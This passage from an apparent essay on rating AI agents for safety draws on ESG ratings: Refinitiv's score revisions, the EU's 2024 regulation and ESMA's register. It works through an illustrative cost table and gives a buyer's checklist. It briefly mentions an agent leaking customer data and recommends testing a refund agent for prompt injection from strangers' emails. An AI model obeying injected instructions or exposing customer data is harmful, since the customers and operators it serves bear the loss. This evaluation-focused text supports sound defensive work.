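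Berg, Fabisik and Sautner argue that Refinitiv had a commercial reason to strengthen this link, since investors choose raters partly on how well their scores predict returns. Companies whose shares had done well in a given year did tend to get better environmental and social scores for that year in the rewriting. This pattern fits their explanation but can't establish intent, and it didn't appear in the overall ESG scores. A Refinitiv spokesperson rejected the study's allegation, according to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*

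An agent rater could create the same illusion unintentionally. Suppose it gives an agent 70 in January, the agent leaks customer data in March, and in April the rater learns about a missing control and lowers the January score to 40. To anyone who later compares January's scores with the year's incidents, the rater will appear to have predicted the leak. The rater should keep the 70 in the January file and publish the 40 as a new score with its own date and a reason.

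Refinitiv began selling access to its original scores as an extra subscription in January 2021. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner could do their study only because they had saved their own copies. For agent scores, the archive should be free and include the indicator values and the formula as well as the totals, so that outsiders can recalculate the scores.

### What the EU requires of ESG raters

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) addresses some of these problems for ESG ratings. Raters must have written policies to ensure that they analyse all the relevant information available to them and follow their own methodology, according to a European Parliament summary. The text of the regulation on Lexaris also requires them to publish an overview of their methods and any changes, and to state whether their analysis looks backward or forward.

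Under EU rules, ESG raters must keep their rating work separate from their other business to prevent conflicts of interest. One set of rules specifies the safeguards for this separation, and another lists what raters must disclose to the public, their users and the companies they rate (A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities*). ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, supervises the raters and can impose fines and periodic penalty payments (A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on fees and fines for ESG rating providers*, 2026).

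ESMA's *Publication or distribution of ESG ratings by third parties* (2026) sets out the transition for existing raters after the regulation began to apply in July 2026. Most had to apply for authorisation by 2 November, while small ones had to give notice by then if they wanted a lighter temporary regime. That regime lasts three years, according to the FMA, Austria's financial regulator. Since 2 November, a fund manager or other third party may publish a rating only if the rater has applied or given notice and appears in ESMA's public register.

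The register temporarily includes raters still waiting for a decision, so a listing in December 2026 doesn't necessarily mean that ESMA has approved the rater. It is also too early to tell whether the rules make ratings more accurate. Britain is further behind, with applications opening on 24 June 2027 and rules taking effect on 29 June 2028 (Wraight (2026), in *FCA finalises rules to make ESG rating providers seek authorisation*).

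### Which rules would suit agent raters

Three of the EU's requirements would work for agent raters with little change: publishing methods and every change to them, keeping ratings separate from other business, and listing raters in a public register. The separation rule would affect agent raters most, since some of them also sell security products or help vendors prepare for certification. Lighter rules for small raters also make sense, because high fees could drive out researchers and leave only companies that sell other products or services.

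Raters of AI agents would need some additional rules because agents change faster. Every published score should name the agent's version and settings, carry an expiry date and remain in an archive. Raters should also have to publish the results of any validation study, even if it finds no link between the score and harm.

One objection is that fixed rules may lock in a poor measure. If a law had adopted the refund agent's four indicators, raters would have to keep scoring them even after attackers found a method that none of the four covered. Vendors would learn how to earn the points, and buyers might take official approval as proof that the score worked. A strict comparability rule could also discourage improvements such as Refinitiv's new treatment of unreported items.

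This is a strong objection to laws that prescribe indicators, weights or a minimum score, but a much weaker one to rules about disclosure, conflicts of interest and archives, which let a rater change its method as long as everyone can see the change. Even those rules can make a worthless score look official, so the register should state whether anyone has tested each score against outcomes. Regulators should wait for good validation evidence before requiring a minimum score.

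### When a buyer should use a score

A buyer can mistakenly approve an unsafe agent or reject a safe one. The second mistake is easy to overlook because nobody reports what the company would have saved by using the agent.

Suppose a large company is considering 100 agents, each for a different job, and 30 of them are unsafe. Approving an unsafe agent costs $90,000 on average, and rejecting a safe one costs $30,000 in lost savings. A useful score would pass 80% of the safe agents and 40% of the unsafe ones. A worthless score that passed the same number of agents would pass 68% of each group. The company can also test an agent in its own setting for $10,000, which catches 90% of unsafe agents and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones, whatever their scores.

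| What the company does | Cost per agent with a useful score | Cost per agent with a worthless score |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every agent | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| Rejects every agent | $21,000 | $21,000 |
| Follows the score alone | $15,000 | $25,080 |
| Tests only the agents that pass the score | $12,920 | $16,070 |
| Tests every agent | $13,750 | $13,750 |

Relying only on a useful score leads to 12 wrong approvals, which cost $1,080,000, and 14 wrong rejections, which cost $420,000, for an average of $15,000 per agent. Testing the agents that pass reduces the wrong approvals to about one. Relying only on a worthless score costs more than rejecting every agent.

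Compared with testing every agent, using the score to shorten the list saves $830 per agent if the score is useful and wastes $2,320 if it is worthless. Shortening the list is therefore the better choice only if the company is at least about 74% confident that the score is useful. The cheaper the tests, the stronger the case for testing every agent. If tests cost more than about $13,000 each, it would be better to rely on a useful score without testing. All these figures are invented, but a buyer can replace them with its own.

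Rejecting a safe agent does very little harm if the buyer needs only one agent and has ten similar candidates, because another can do the same job. In that case, even a moderately useful score can help shorten the list.

A buyer could work through a decision in this order:

1. Compare the report with the purchase. If the score has expired, or covers a different version, different tools or looser settings, ignore it and ask for a new rating.
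2. Read the separate results before the total. Reject an agent that lacks a control the job can't do without, whatever its score.
3. Look for evidence that the score predicts the relevant harm. If there is some, or if there are many similar candidates, use the score to shorten the list, but don't drop an agent over a gap that its range could explain.
4. Test the remaining agents in the buyer's own setting if they can spend money, delete records, see personal data or read messages from strangers.
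5. Ignore the total if most of its points are self-reported, or if the rater won't publish its method and past scores.

The online shop would stop at the fourth step with the refund agent, which pays out money and reads strangers' emails. The shop should test the agent for prompt injection before it handles a real customer, using the shop's own refund limits and a copy of its order system.
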